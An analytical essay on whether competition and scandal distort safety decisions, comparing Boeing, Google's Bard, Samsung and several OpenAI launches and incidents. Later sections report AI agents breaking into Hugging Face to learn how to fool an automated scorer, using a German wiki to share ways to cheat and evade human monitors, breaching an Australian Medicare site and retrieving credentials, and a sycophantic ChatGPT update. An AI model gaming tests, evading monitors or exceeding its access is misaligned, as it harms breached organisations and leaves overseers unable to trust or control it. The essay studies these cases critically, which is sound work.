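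A promise about pilot training did more harm. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would make it cheaper for airlines. In December 2011, Boeing agreed to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

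The MAX's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot command. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. The Committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about this test. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and training. That year managers also rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because it could have jeopardized the training promise.

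In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Within hours of the approval, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the redesign. In both 737 MAX crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

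In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 employees whom it had authorised to check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39% said they had felt undue pressure, most of them more than once. The survey also found that 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. When members of Congress later asked about these figures, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, and that competition never took priority over safety. The Committee cites no similar Boeing survey from before the A320neo, so it is hard to say how much of the pressure came from the race with Airbus.

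All three claims have some support in this case. Airlines were flying the MAX by May 2017, probably years before they could have had an entirely new aircraft. Boeing cut testing hours, and the MAX was plainly unsafe, but nobody has connected the 2,000 hours to the crashes. The failure to reassess MCAS after its redesign matters much more, and so does the training promise, which gave employees a reason to make a dangerous system sound minor. Boeing made the promise several months after the telephone call and redesigned MCAS about five years after it, so it made neither decision in an acute crisis. The call still influenced both, because Boeing responded to it with an aircraft whose main attraction was how little airlines would have to change.

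A new aircraft might not have been safe either. Regulators grounded Boeing's 787, a new design, in January 2013 after two battery fires, and accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions and weak oversight there too. Boeing's problems therefore predated the A320neo.

### Google's code red and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Google had done much of the research behind such products but had not released one to consumers, partly out of caution about the ethical problems. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, reports that senior managers declared a "code red" in December and changed how much risk the company would accept. A code red is an internal declaration that moves staff and attention to one urgent competitive problem. According to employees, Google's leaders thought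 the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment. Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and opened it to the public in March.

Employees who tried Bard before the launch found serious faults. *Google launched Bard despite major ethical concerns from its employees* (2023), a summary of the same investigation, says Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former staff. Bard had given dangerous advice on how to land a plane, and one employee wrote that its answers about scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". Another pleaded with Google not to launch Bard in a post that about 7,000 people saw in an internal group, according to PC Gamer's *Google employees reportedly begged it not to release 'pathological liar' AI chatbot*.

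The fate of the formal safety review is less certain. Bloomberg reported that the head of AI governance overruled a risk evaluation by members of her own team. In Fox Business' *Former Google employee*, an unnamed former employee made the more serious allegation that the reviewers had judged Bard unsafe and that the head of AI governance had edited their answers before passing them to senior managers. One anonymous source is not enough to establish that she did. If she only overruled the reviewers, Google's leaders could still have known about the objections, but if she changed the answers, they may have approved a launch without seeing the warning, much as Nokia's executives approved schedules without knowing how late the software was.

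Google responded by publicly admitting Bard's flaws, which its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, emphasised on the television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023 (Fordyce and Murray, 2023, *CEO Sundar Pichai uses Google’s PR offensive to highlight Bard’s flaws*). This was more honest than claiming that the chatbot was reliable, but calling a product an experiment does not make its diving advice any safer to follow.

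Google went from holding back a chatbot to releasing one in under four months, which is good evidence that ChatGPT hurried its launch. But there is little evidence that Google tested Bard less than it otherwise would have. In the weeks before the announcement, it had asked more employees to try its chatbots. Its responsible AI team lost at least three members in January, though they were among about 12,000 people laid off by Google and its parent company.

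Google seems to have changed how it responded to a bad result. A few months earlier, dangerous answers would probably have been a reason to keep a chatbot inside the company. Now managers treated them as faults that users would tolerate. Launching Bard was less safe than waiting because it exposed the public to the chatbot's bad advice. The launch may have added much less danger overall than that exposure suggests, because people could already get bad advice from ChatGPT.

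### GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. The Sun Journal reported that staff felt pressed to rush and had to fit the tests into a single week, despite complaints. Most employees still expected the model to pass.

A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the team had planned for this. In April the representative warned senior managers that time would be short, and they agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for weeks and had human evaluators in several cities ready to start as soon as the model arrived, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results.

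The representative said a week had been enough to finish the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat the experience. OpenAI's spokesperson denied cutting corners, said the company had held back some of the model's multimedia features for more safety work, and promised more time in future.

Both sides therefore agree that testing was rushed, but disagree about whether the rush made the testing worse. GPT-4o was the first major model to go through this process, so there was no earlier round of tests to compare the results with. Nobody has shown that an extra week would have changed the result or that the model was more dangerous than OpenAI believed.

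It is also unclear whether a rival caused the rush. No one in the account described OpenAI moving the date, and no one blamed a particular release by another company. OpenAI may have chosen 13 May to get ahead of Google's conference the next day, but that would not explain why its leaders left only a week for the tests. They could have finished the model earlier or planned a smaller launch.

The fallback of launching the older model is the most useful detail for other developers. It let OpenAI keep its launch date and still act on a bad result, so the safety team did not have to argue for cancelling an event the whole company was expecting. But it depended on the tests finding something alarming, so OpenAI would launch the newer model if the tests were too hurried to find a problem. A stronger version would have launched the older model unless the team finished its analysis and was satisfied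 with the newer one.

### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. A week later, as technology shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model impressive on social media and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January.

DeepSeek does not seem to have changed o3-mini's release date, although the launch looks like an early response to a rival and Altman had practically announced one. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman wrote that o3-mini was finished, that outside safety researchers had tested it and that it would be out in about two weeks. It came out exactly two weeks later. The outside testing therefore took place before R1's release.

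OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on 2 February. That launch may have been one of those Altman meant, but OpenAI had not announced a date for it beforehand. The company published its safety report on deep research on 25 February, more than three weeks after the first customers could use it. Outsiders therefore could not check the tests when the product came out, and a company in a hurry can easily leave such a report until after launch. The delay does not show that the tests themselves were late or incomplete.

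### OpenAI's code red and GPT-5.2

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which outscored OpenAI's models on several tests. On 1 December Altman sent staff a memo declaring a code red and calling for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He told them to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo.

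Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* quotes a report in The Verge that OpenAI had brought the model's launch forward from later in December to 9 December because of pressure from competitors. Sun (2025) gives the same account. Both rely on The Verge's unnamed sources, so neither independently confirms the other.

OpenAI disputed this. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but "that's not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". She said the company had been working on the model for many months (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Executives added that some customers had been trying it for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before the code red.

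That reply rebuts the claim that OpenAI built a model in ten days, which few informed people would make. The Verge's sources also said that the model was ready, and claimed only that OpenAI had moved the launch, which is easiest to do with a finished model. Simo did deny that the code red had determined the week of the launch, so the two accounts conflict. The Verge published its report before the launch, and the model came out within two days of the date it gave, which makes its sources somewhat more credible. They evidently knew the schedule, though they could have been wrong about the reason for it. If they were right, OpenAI brought the launch forward by at most about three weeks.

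There is no good evidence that OpenAI cut its safety testing to bring forward the launch of GPT-5.2. Customers including the legal AI company Harvey, the file-management company Box and the retail software company Shopify had several weeks of early access, but they were testing how well the model did their work. Their access therefore does not show how long anyone spent looking for dangerous capabilities. Simo said that the model was better than its predecessors on "pretty much every dimension of safety", but the examples were self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. These matter, particularly as OpenAI faced several lawsuits over users' suicides, but a model could improve on all of them and still be better than its predecessors at helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

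OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 less than a month later. The shorter gap could mean less testing, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and a small update may need less testing than a new generation of model. To judge whether OpenAI did less testing, an outsider would need to know which tests it planned to run before 1 December and which it had finished by the launch.

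OpenAI's adults-only features were late. The company had said they would arrive in December, but when it launched GPT-5.2 it was still testing its system for estimating users' ages in some countries, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Simo said the company was still working on identifying teenagers without misidentifying adults. OpenAI may have held the features back until this safeguard worked, even during a code red. The delay could also be a side effect of the code red, if the staff who would have finished the system were busy with other work.

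### Launches in 2026

No public case from 2026 is as clear as that of GPT-5.2, whose developer reportedly brought its launch forward because of a particular rival. The best-documented changes of plan that year were a delay and a cancellation. OpenAI delayed Astra in August because it feared hackers would misuse the model, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It dropped another model in September, as Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026) identifies the dropped model as GPT-6.1 Astra.

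These decisions show that a developer can hold back a model in a very competitive market. They are weaker evidence about how rivals' releases affect launch timing, because both came after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, when regulators and journalists were watching the company closely. An early launch that went wrong would have been far more damaging then than usual.

The public record also overrepresents delays, because companies readily announce that they have postponed a model for safety reasons but have no reason to announce that they shortened a test to beat a competitor. Outsiders usually learn about shortened tests from unhappy employees, often only after the launch. Bloomberg's investigation of Bard, for example, came out about a month after Bard opened to the public. Some launches from late 2026 may look different once their testers have talked to reporters.

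Less testing before a launch does not necessarily mean less safety. After disclosing its own breaches on 30 July, Anthropic said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems. Stopping tests that have led models to attack real systems removes an immediate danger, but the company then knows less about what its next model can do. Anyone comparing the amount of testing before two launches would therefore have to find out why a test was missing.

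### Habit or gambling

Threat-rigidity theory predicts that an overtaken company will do what it has practised most, while prospect theory predicts that it will take risks it would have refused while it was ahead. Google's behaviour in 2022 is the best evidence for prospect theory's prediction. Google had habitually kept its chatbots from the public, but within weeks of ChatGPT's release its managers had abandoned that practice and, according to employees, knowingly accepted more risk. Staff had told them about the faults, at least in general terms, so a failure to look for problems cannot alone explain the decision.

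Boeing's decision fits habit better than gambling. Its executives had been planning a new aircraft, but when they were about to lose a major customer, they chose to update the 737, which Boeing had been building since the 1960s. The Committee describes the new aircraft as the gamble that Boeing was reluctant to take. The 737 MAX turned out to be very dangerous, but in 2011 it probably looked like the cautious choice, at a third of the price of a new aircraft. A disastrous result therefore doesn't show that a company was gambling, because it may have been trying to avoid risk.

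OpenAI's code red also looks more like habit than a gamble. Altman took control of priorities, saved resources by delaying other projects and concentrated on the product the company knew best. Keegan reports in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that the delayed work included the company's pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks) and its video app, Sora 2. Executives gambling to regain the lead might have put more money into such projects. Launching a finished model a little early was not a big change for a company that had released another the month before.

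Some of the evidence also fits prospect theory. Keegan suggests that Altman feared ChatGPT might not earn enough to pay for about $1.4 trillion in deals, which is a large potential loss. Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than expected, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*, and the company hoped to end the code red in January. The most important decisions therefore came when the loss looked largest, which is when prospect theory predicts that people will take the biggest risks. But The Verge's sources said the model was ready to launch, and without evidence that anybody skipped a test, there is no clear sign that the company gambled on safety.

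The GPT-4o launch fits neither explanation very well. OpenAI's leaders set an ambitious date, as they often did, and the safety team found a way to meet it. The fallback limited the risk, and gamblers have little reason to limit risk. Everyday pressure, which on one view does more harm than crises, explains this launch at least as well as anything a rival did.

The same early launch can therefore mean different things at different companies. If a developer ships a new model every month or two, it can respond to a rival without doing anything unusual, and its executives may not feel they are taking a risk. A developer that has usually waited for its test results has to break with its own practice, and somebody will probably have to argue for it. In the four-week case, launching in ten days would be much better evidence of a gamble if the company had always waited for its biology studies than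 if it had previously launched with studies unfinished.

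## Public scandals: whether the response fixes the fault or protects the company

After a rival's release, executives can argue about testing in private. In a scandal they also face lawyers, regulators and reporters, and anything they write may end up in court or in a newspaper. Admitting a fault can bring lawsuits and fines, whether or not doing so helps fix the product.

Explaining a fault is usually legally riskier for a company than repairing it. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, people suing a company generally cannot use a repair it made after an accident to prove that it was negligent or that its product was defective. This rule does not cover an email explaining why managers left the fault in place. A company's lawyers may therefore encourage engineers to fix a product quickly but advise them not to write about the cause.

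Companies also restrict who sees the evidence. Executives often put lawyers in charge of an internal investigation, partly because communications with lawyers are easier to keep out of court. Fewer engineers then see the full record, so the company may fail to connect the fault to one that another team noticed months earlier. Lawyers can therefore restrict information much as threat-rigidity theory predicts, even when nobody is frightened.

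Fixing the fault usually protects the company too, because a second accident would be much harder to excuse than the first. The two aims conflict mainly when a full explanation would expose other bad decisions, or when nobody outside the company knows about the fault yet.

### Boeing after the Lion Air crash

The first of the two 737 MAX crashes, on 29 October 2018, killed all 189 people on a Lion Air flight. In early November Boeing sent airlines instructions for dealing with the kind of sensor failure involved, and the FAA made them compulsory. Neither Boeing's instructions nor the FAA's order named the MCAS software. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November.

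The SEC found in 2022 that an internal Boeing review had identified MCAS as a safety issue, and that Boeing was already redesigning it to fix the fault when it issued a press release on 27 November 2018. The release said the aircraft was safe and selected details from the Indonesian investigators' report that pointed to the pilots and the airline's maintenance. It didn't mention the safety issue or the redesign. Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

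That December, the FAA estimated that if nobody changed the software, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even assuming that 99 out of 100 crews responded correctly within ten seconds. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software. The public saw the estimate a year later, when the House committee investigating the MAX released it at a hearing.

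The estimate was less alarming over a few months than it sounds. The FAA expected a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft. If each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one for every 9,600 years of flying by a single aircraft. Roughly 350 were in service over the following four months, so the estimated chance of a crash in that time was a little over 1%. An official could sincerely have thought this risk acceptable while waiting for better software. But an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, and the assumption about pilots now looks much too optimistic. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

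Boeing also had a respectable reason for taking its time over the repair. In a recorded meeting in late November 2018, its executives told the American Airlines pilots' union that they did not want to rush and fix the wrong thing. This was a good reason to test the software carefully, but a weak one for keeping the planes in passenger service in the meantime. Boeing had found the immediate cause within weeks. Airlines and pilots could not check Boeing's reasoning, because Boeing decided how much to tell them about the software and the FAA kept its estimate private.

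### Samsung's replacement batteries

Samsung rushed its response to the Galaxy Note 7 fires and fixed only part of the problem. It launched the phone on 19 August 2016, and some soon caught fire. On 2 September, Samsung offered to exchange all 2.5 million phones it had shipped, a few days before Apple was due to present a new iPhone.

Samsung used two battery suppliers. That October, The Wall Street Journal reported that scans of some faulty phones had shown a bulge in batteries from one supplier but not the other. Nobody could explain the bulge, but customers and phone networks were demanding an answer, and the head of Samsung's phone business decided that the company knew enough. Samsung blamed the supplier of the bulging batteries and used the other supplier's batteries in the replacement phones.

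Then the replacement phones started catching fire, including one on an airliner preparing to leave Louisville, Kentucky. Samsung stopped making the phone on 11 October. It then had about 700 staff test 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries, and hired three outside firms to investigate. In January 2017 it announced that the two suppliers' batteries had failed for different reasons. The first supplier's casing was too small and bent the electrodes at one corner. The second supplier's welding had left sharp points that could pierce the layer separating the electrodes.

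Samsung's quick exchange was generous to customers and hard to call a cover-up. The company had to get the first phones out of people's hands at once, but refunds would have done that just as fast. It did not need to send out new phones before it understood the fires. The replacements were the part of the response that protected the company, because they kept the product on sale.

Outside checks did not prevent the second failure. Samsung began exchanging phones without the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, but the Commission joined in mid-September and accepted the replacement phones as a remedy. Outside investigators were much more useful once Samsung had stopped selling the phone and no longer had a launch to protect.

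An AI developer could make the same mistake by blaming a model's bad behaviour on one set of training data and releasing a retrained model within days. If the behaviour had a second cause, it would come back after the company had said publicly that the problem was fixed.

### The Tylenol recall

Johnson & Johnson's response to the Tylenol poisonings is the usual example of a company that put customers first. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules of the painkiller that somebody had laced with cyanide. The company recalled about 31 million bottles, which cost around $100 million, and was selling Tylenol again within weeks in packaging designed to reveal tampering. Tylenol recovered most of its lost sales in about a year.

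Admitting the danger was unusually easy for Johnson & Johnson. Investigators believed that a stranger had poisoned the capsules in shops, so executives did not have to explain a decision of their own. The company kept selling capsules, which were easy to open and refill, until another poisoning killed a woman in New York State in 1986. The recall is good evidence that a company under pressure can accept a large immediate loss, but weaker evidence that it will admit its own fault.

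### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please its users. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had not only flattered people but also encouraged their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

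OpenAI first published a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, promising better training and more guardrails. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *30th April 2025*, called it relatively thin and said several journalists had already been in touch about the story. Two days later OpenAI published the longer account, in which it admitted much more, so in this case public attention seems to have led the company to disclose more.

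The update had combined several changes that each looked useful. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. None of the tests the company used to decide on a launch checked for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

Before the launch, some expert testers had told colleagues that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI acknowledged that it was wrong to trust these results over the testers' impressions. Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, thought this was the company's biggest mistake.

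OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and a model's personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarised this as testing a model's quirks like any other safety risk. The change lowers the standard of proof for delaying a launch, so a tester with a bad feeling and no data could in principle hold up a release.

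OpenAI found a plausible cause, though it said only that the training changes had probably contributed. Outsiders could confirm the flattery by talking to ChatGPT, but they could not inspect the training signals or read what the testers had written. OpenAI chose what to publish about its own decisions, but it could not have hidden the flattery, because many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had posted examples. Admitting the fault was also fairly low-risk, since OpenAI could restore the old model in days and still keep its customers.

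### The terms of the Hugging Face inquiry

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was more serious, and the victim had already called in the FBI. Three days after OpenAI took responsibility, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* that former OpenAI board member Helen Toner and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman both wanted a fuller account. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised a technical report, overseen by its Safety and Security Committee, and said it was working with outside advisers.

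Those advisers included two METR researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Redwood Research's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt. The three set out the terms of their investigation in their report. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents' reasoning was and whether the agents tried to hide their actions. OpenAI set the period at 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but the investigators could describe their terms and say whether it had removed anything important.

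The agreement left out some of the most important questions, including how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs would be enough. The investigators also did not cover the message boards that agents had used since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. They could not run the experimental model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

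METR had publicly described a much fuller inquiry a few weeks earlier. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected this to take weeks or months, but thought a narrower first inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. The inquiry it got was close to the narrower one, with interviews but no access to the training data.

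Critics attacked both the limited time and the dependence on OpenAI. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford compared the work to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI about the limited scope. David Krueger of the University of Montreal argued that groups like METR need a developer's goodwill to keep their access, so they have to consider how hard they can press the developer. He wanted dozens of people with no such relationship to have as much time and access as they needed.

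Despite these objections, the three investigators did more than repeat OpenAI's account. OpenAI had planned for two days on site but invited them back twice because its first selection of about 285 transcripts was inadequate. They ended up with about 1,300. To check whether anything was missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI would have had trouble passing this check if it had been hiding the worst transcripts.

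Greenblatt and the METR pair also found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Early reports had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers, but protecting the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

Six days was still very little time for so much material. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of it, and admitted they could not rule out that it had misled them. With more days on site, they could have read more of the material themselves.

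OpenAI went beyond its legal duties in the United States. Nolan notes that no US law required it to disclose such an incident, though the European Union's AI Act may have. OpenAI could also have refused to admit outside investigators. The investigators called the exercise an "excellent precedent", but their praise carries less weight because they hoped to return. OpenAI later dismissed METR's technical contact at the company, though it has not linked the dismissal to the inquiry.

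Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's own report was less technical than the one Hugging Face had published a month before, and that it left out the prompt researchers had given the agents. The outside report partly filled this gap by explaining that the instructions had told agents to use only one specified weakness. The two reports established how the attack happened, but the investigators' terms kept them from judging why the models behaved that way, so outsiders mostly had to trust OpenAI on the deeper cause.

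### The German wiki

The best reason to doubt the voluntary approach emerged less than two weeks after those reports. For about two months, agents had used a little-known German programming wiki as another message board, making more than 15,000 edits to share ways to cheat and avoid human monitors. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, documented this, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters published the story.

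Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the incident for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the complaint, which was about executives. It argued that the incident resembled cases it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. The argument has some merit, since the wiki suffered much less than Hugging Face did. But two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the July breach whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says the company refused to answer.

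The European Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report about the wiki, without saying when. OpenAI may therefore have told a regulator that could demand the information while refusing to tell legislators who could not. The voluntary reporting framework that OpenAI published later that month may well be useful, but it came only after journalists had shown that the company's own choices about disclosure left out a case people wanted to know about.

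### The Medicare portal

By then, OpenAI had known about a more sensitive incident for several weeks. On 19 June, an agent had broken into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was harmless. Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, reports that it was trying to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it could not find the figure, it discovered a way to run commands on the server and looked through internal files. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records.

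OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it had started searching old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later. In between, it published its report on the Hugging Face attack and launched Astra. Nobody has shown that either event delayed the warning.

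The company sent the warning to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator, so the Australian government was responsible for part of the delay. The documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so both sides were thinking about how the news would look.

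The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach at the United Nations in late September. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported the complaint that OpenAI had waited nearly three months from the date of the breach. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have responded better. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that Albanese then described OpenAI as having been constructive and open since the breach became public.

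Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to warn people with partial information (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). The chief executive, Sam Altman, did not appear (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026).

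The warning was inaccurate despite the delay. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its apology 18 days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have discovered this in the meantime, in which case the change was an ordinary correction. But an agency that believed the first message might have left those credentials in use, and its staff could have started checking a month earlier if OpenAI had told them what it suspected.

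OpenAI seems to have found the immediate cause. It says the model was internal and lacked the full safeguards of its public products, and that it has since restricted network access and expanded monitoring. Outsiders could check the Australian side. Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Services Australia's testers had confirmed the weakness in the website and that the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was investigating. But outsiders still relied on OpenAI to tell them what instructions the agent had received and how it had reasoned.

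OpenAI had almost complete control over disclosure until September, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have found the breach without the email. The company still searched for incidents nobody was accusing it of, spending over $500,000 a day, and had warned more than 100 organisations by October. This counts in its favour, because a company that cared only about its reputation would have had good reason not to look.

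### Faults that nobody outside has noticed

In these AI cases, OpenAI disclosed faults fastest when outsiders had already noticed them. It began withdrawing the flattering update within three days, while users were posting examples. It took public responsibility for the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in the week before. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, which knew nothing of the problem. It publicly acknowledged the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it.

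We would expect this from a company protecting itself, because it can stay silent only while nobody else knows. But four cases are very few, and there are other explanations. The attack on Hugging Face was far larger than the Medicare breach and easier to recognise as urgent. By August OpenAI was also sorting through an enormous number of old runs, so some delay was probably unavoidable.

OpenAI's records could distinguish between these explanations. For each of the 100 or more organisations it has warned, the company must know roughly when its staff confirmed the incident and when they sent the warning. If organisations that had already noticed something were usually warned sooner than others with equally serious breaches, the company's interests probably influenced the timing. A backlog would be a more likely cause of the delays if the most serious cases came first, whether or not the organisations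 had noticed anything.

George and colleagues expect managers who fear losing control to choose conventional remedies. OpenAI's apology, outside reviewers and reporting framework are remedies of this kind, as was Samsung's exchange programme. Such remedies can be sincere and still leave the fault in place.

In the four-week case, suppose the company launches after ten days without finishing the biology study, and a newspaper later reports that the early results were worrying. The executives could apologise, add a filter and announce an outside review limited to the filter. That would calm reporters and might reduce the danger. To fix the fault, they would also have to let the biologists finish the study and the reviewers ask who decided to stop it.

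## Whether rules written in advance hold under pressure

A company can make some safety decisions before a crisis starts. Executives then have time to consult people and no launch to protect, so they can write down which test results would make them wait and who may stop a test. When the crisis comes, they follow the rule instead of deciding again. Economists call this precommitment. It also makes distortion easier to detect, because the written rule records what the company wanted before the crisis.

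A rule written in advance binds people only if it is clear enough that nobody can plausibly argue it doesn't apply. Someone other than the person who wants to break it must also be able to see the breach, and changing the rule must take longer than the crisis lasts. NASA's O-ring constraint was too easy to change, because the office that had imposed it could waive it for each flight.

### Error budgets

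Software companies have a rule, called an error budget, that meets these conditions fairly well. A team first agrees how much of the time its service must work. A target of 99.9% allows 43.2 minutes of failure in 30 days. Developers can launch new features as long as some of this allowance remains, even though launches often cause failures. Once the service has used it up, feature launches stop and engineers work on reliability, though urgent repairs and security fixes usually continue.

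Suppose the service fails for 30 minutes on day 3 and for 13.2 minutes on day 20. Together these failures use up the budget, which covers the previous 30 days. Launches stop until day 33, when the first failure drops out of the count and the team gets 30 minutes back. Nobody has to argue on day 20 about whether the service is stable enough, because everyone can see the same figure and agreed to the limit before they knew whose feature it would delay.

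A senior executive can usually overrule the freeze, for example to meet a date promised to a customer. If a launch on day 21 then causes another 20 minutes of failure, the 30-day total reaches 63.2 minutes and availability falls to about 99.85%. On day 33 the team gets back 10 minutes of budget instead of 30. The executive must also make the exception in front of colleagues who accepted earlier freezes. A company can survive one such exception a year, but developers will stop taking the freeze seriously if executives make one every month.

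Error budgets work partly because failures are frequent, measurable and mostly harmless. A team may use up its budget several times a year and have to stop launches each time, so stopping becomes a habit that can last through a crisis. An AI developer can't set a budget for harms as severe as its model helping someone make a pathogen. It has to base its rules on predictions of harm, which people can dispute, and it rarely gets to practise following those rules.

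### OpenAI's rival clause

AI developers have protected one part of their rules from competitive pressure rather well, namely the baseline they use to judge how much danger a model adds. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's framework, in the version that METR excerpts, uses a baseline without generative AI. For help with new biological weapons, Anthropic compares its models with a world where the best AI is from 2023. If the companies used today's tools as the baseline, every strong model from a rival would make the next one look less dangerous.

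Honest experts could still disagree about whether a model has crossed these thresholds. Google DeepMind's lowest threshold for biological and similar weapons, for example, depends on whether a model adds expected harm "at severe scale". METR lists the company among those with conditions for halting both release and development, but executives can avoid a halt by concluding that the model is just below the threshold.

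Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguard requirements for dangerous models if another developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering them does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

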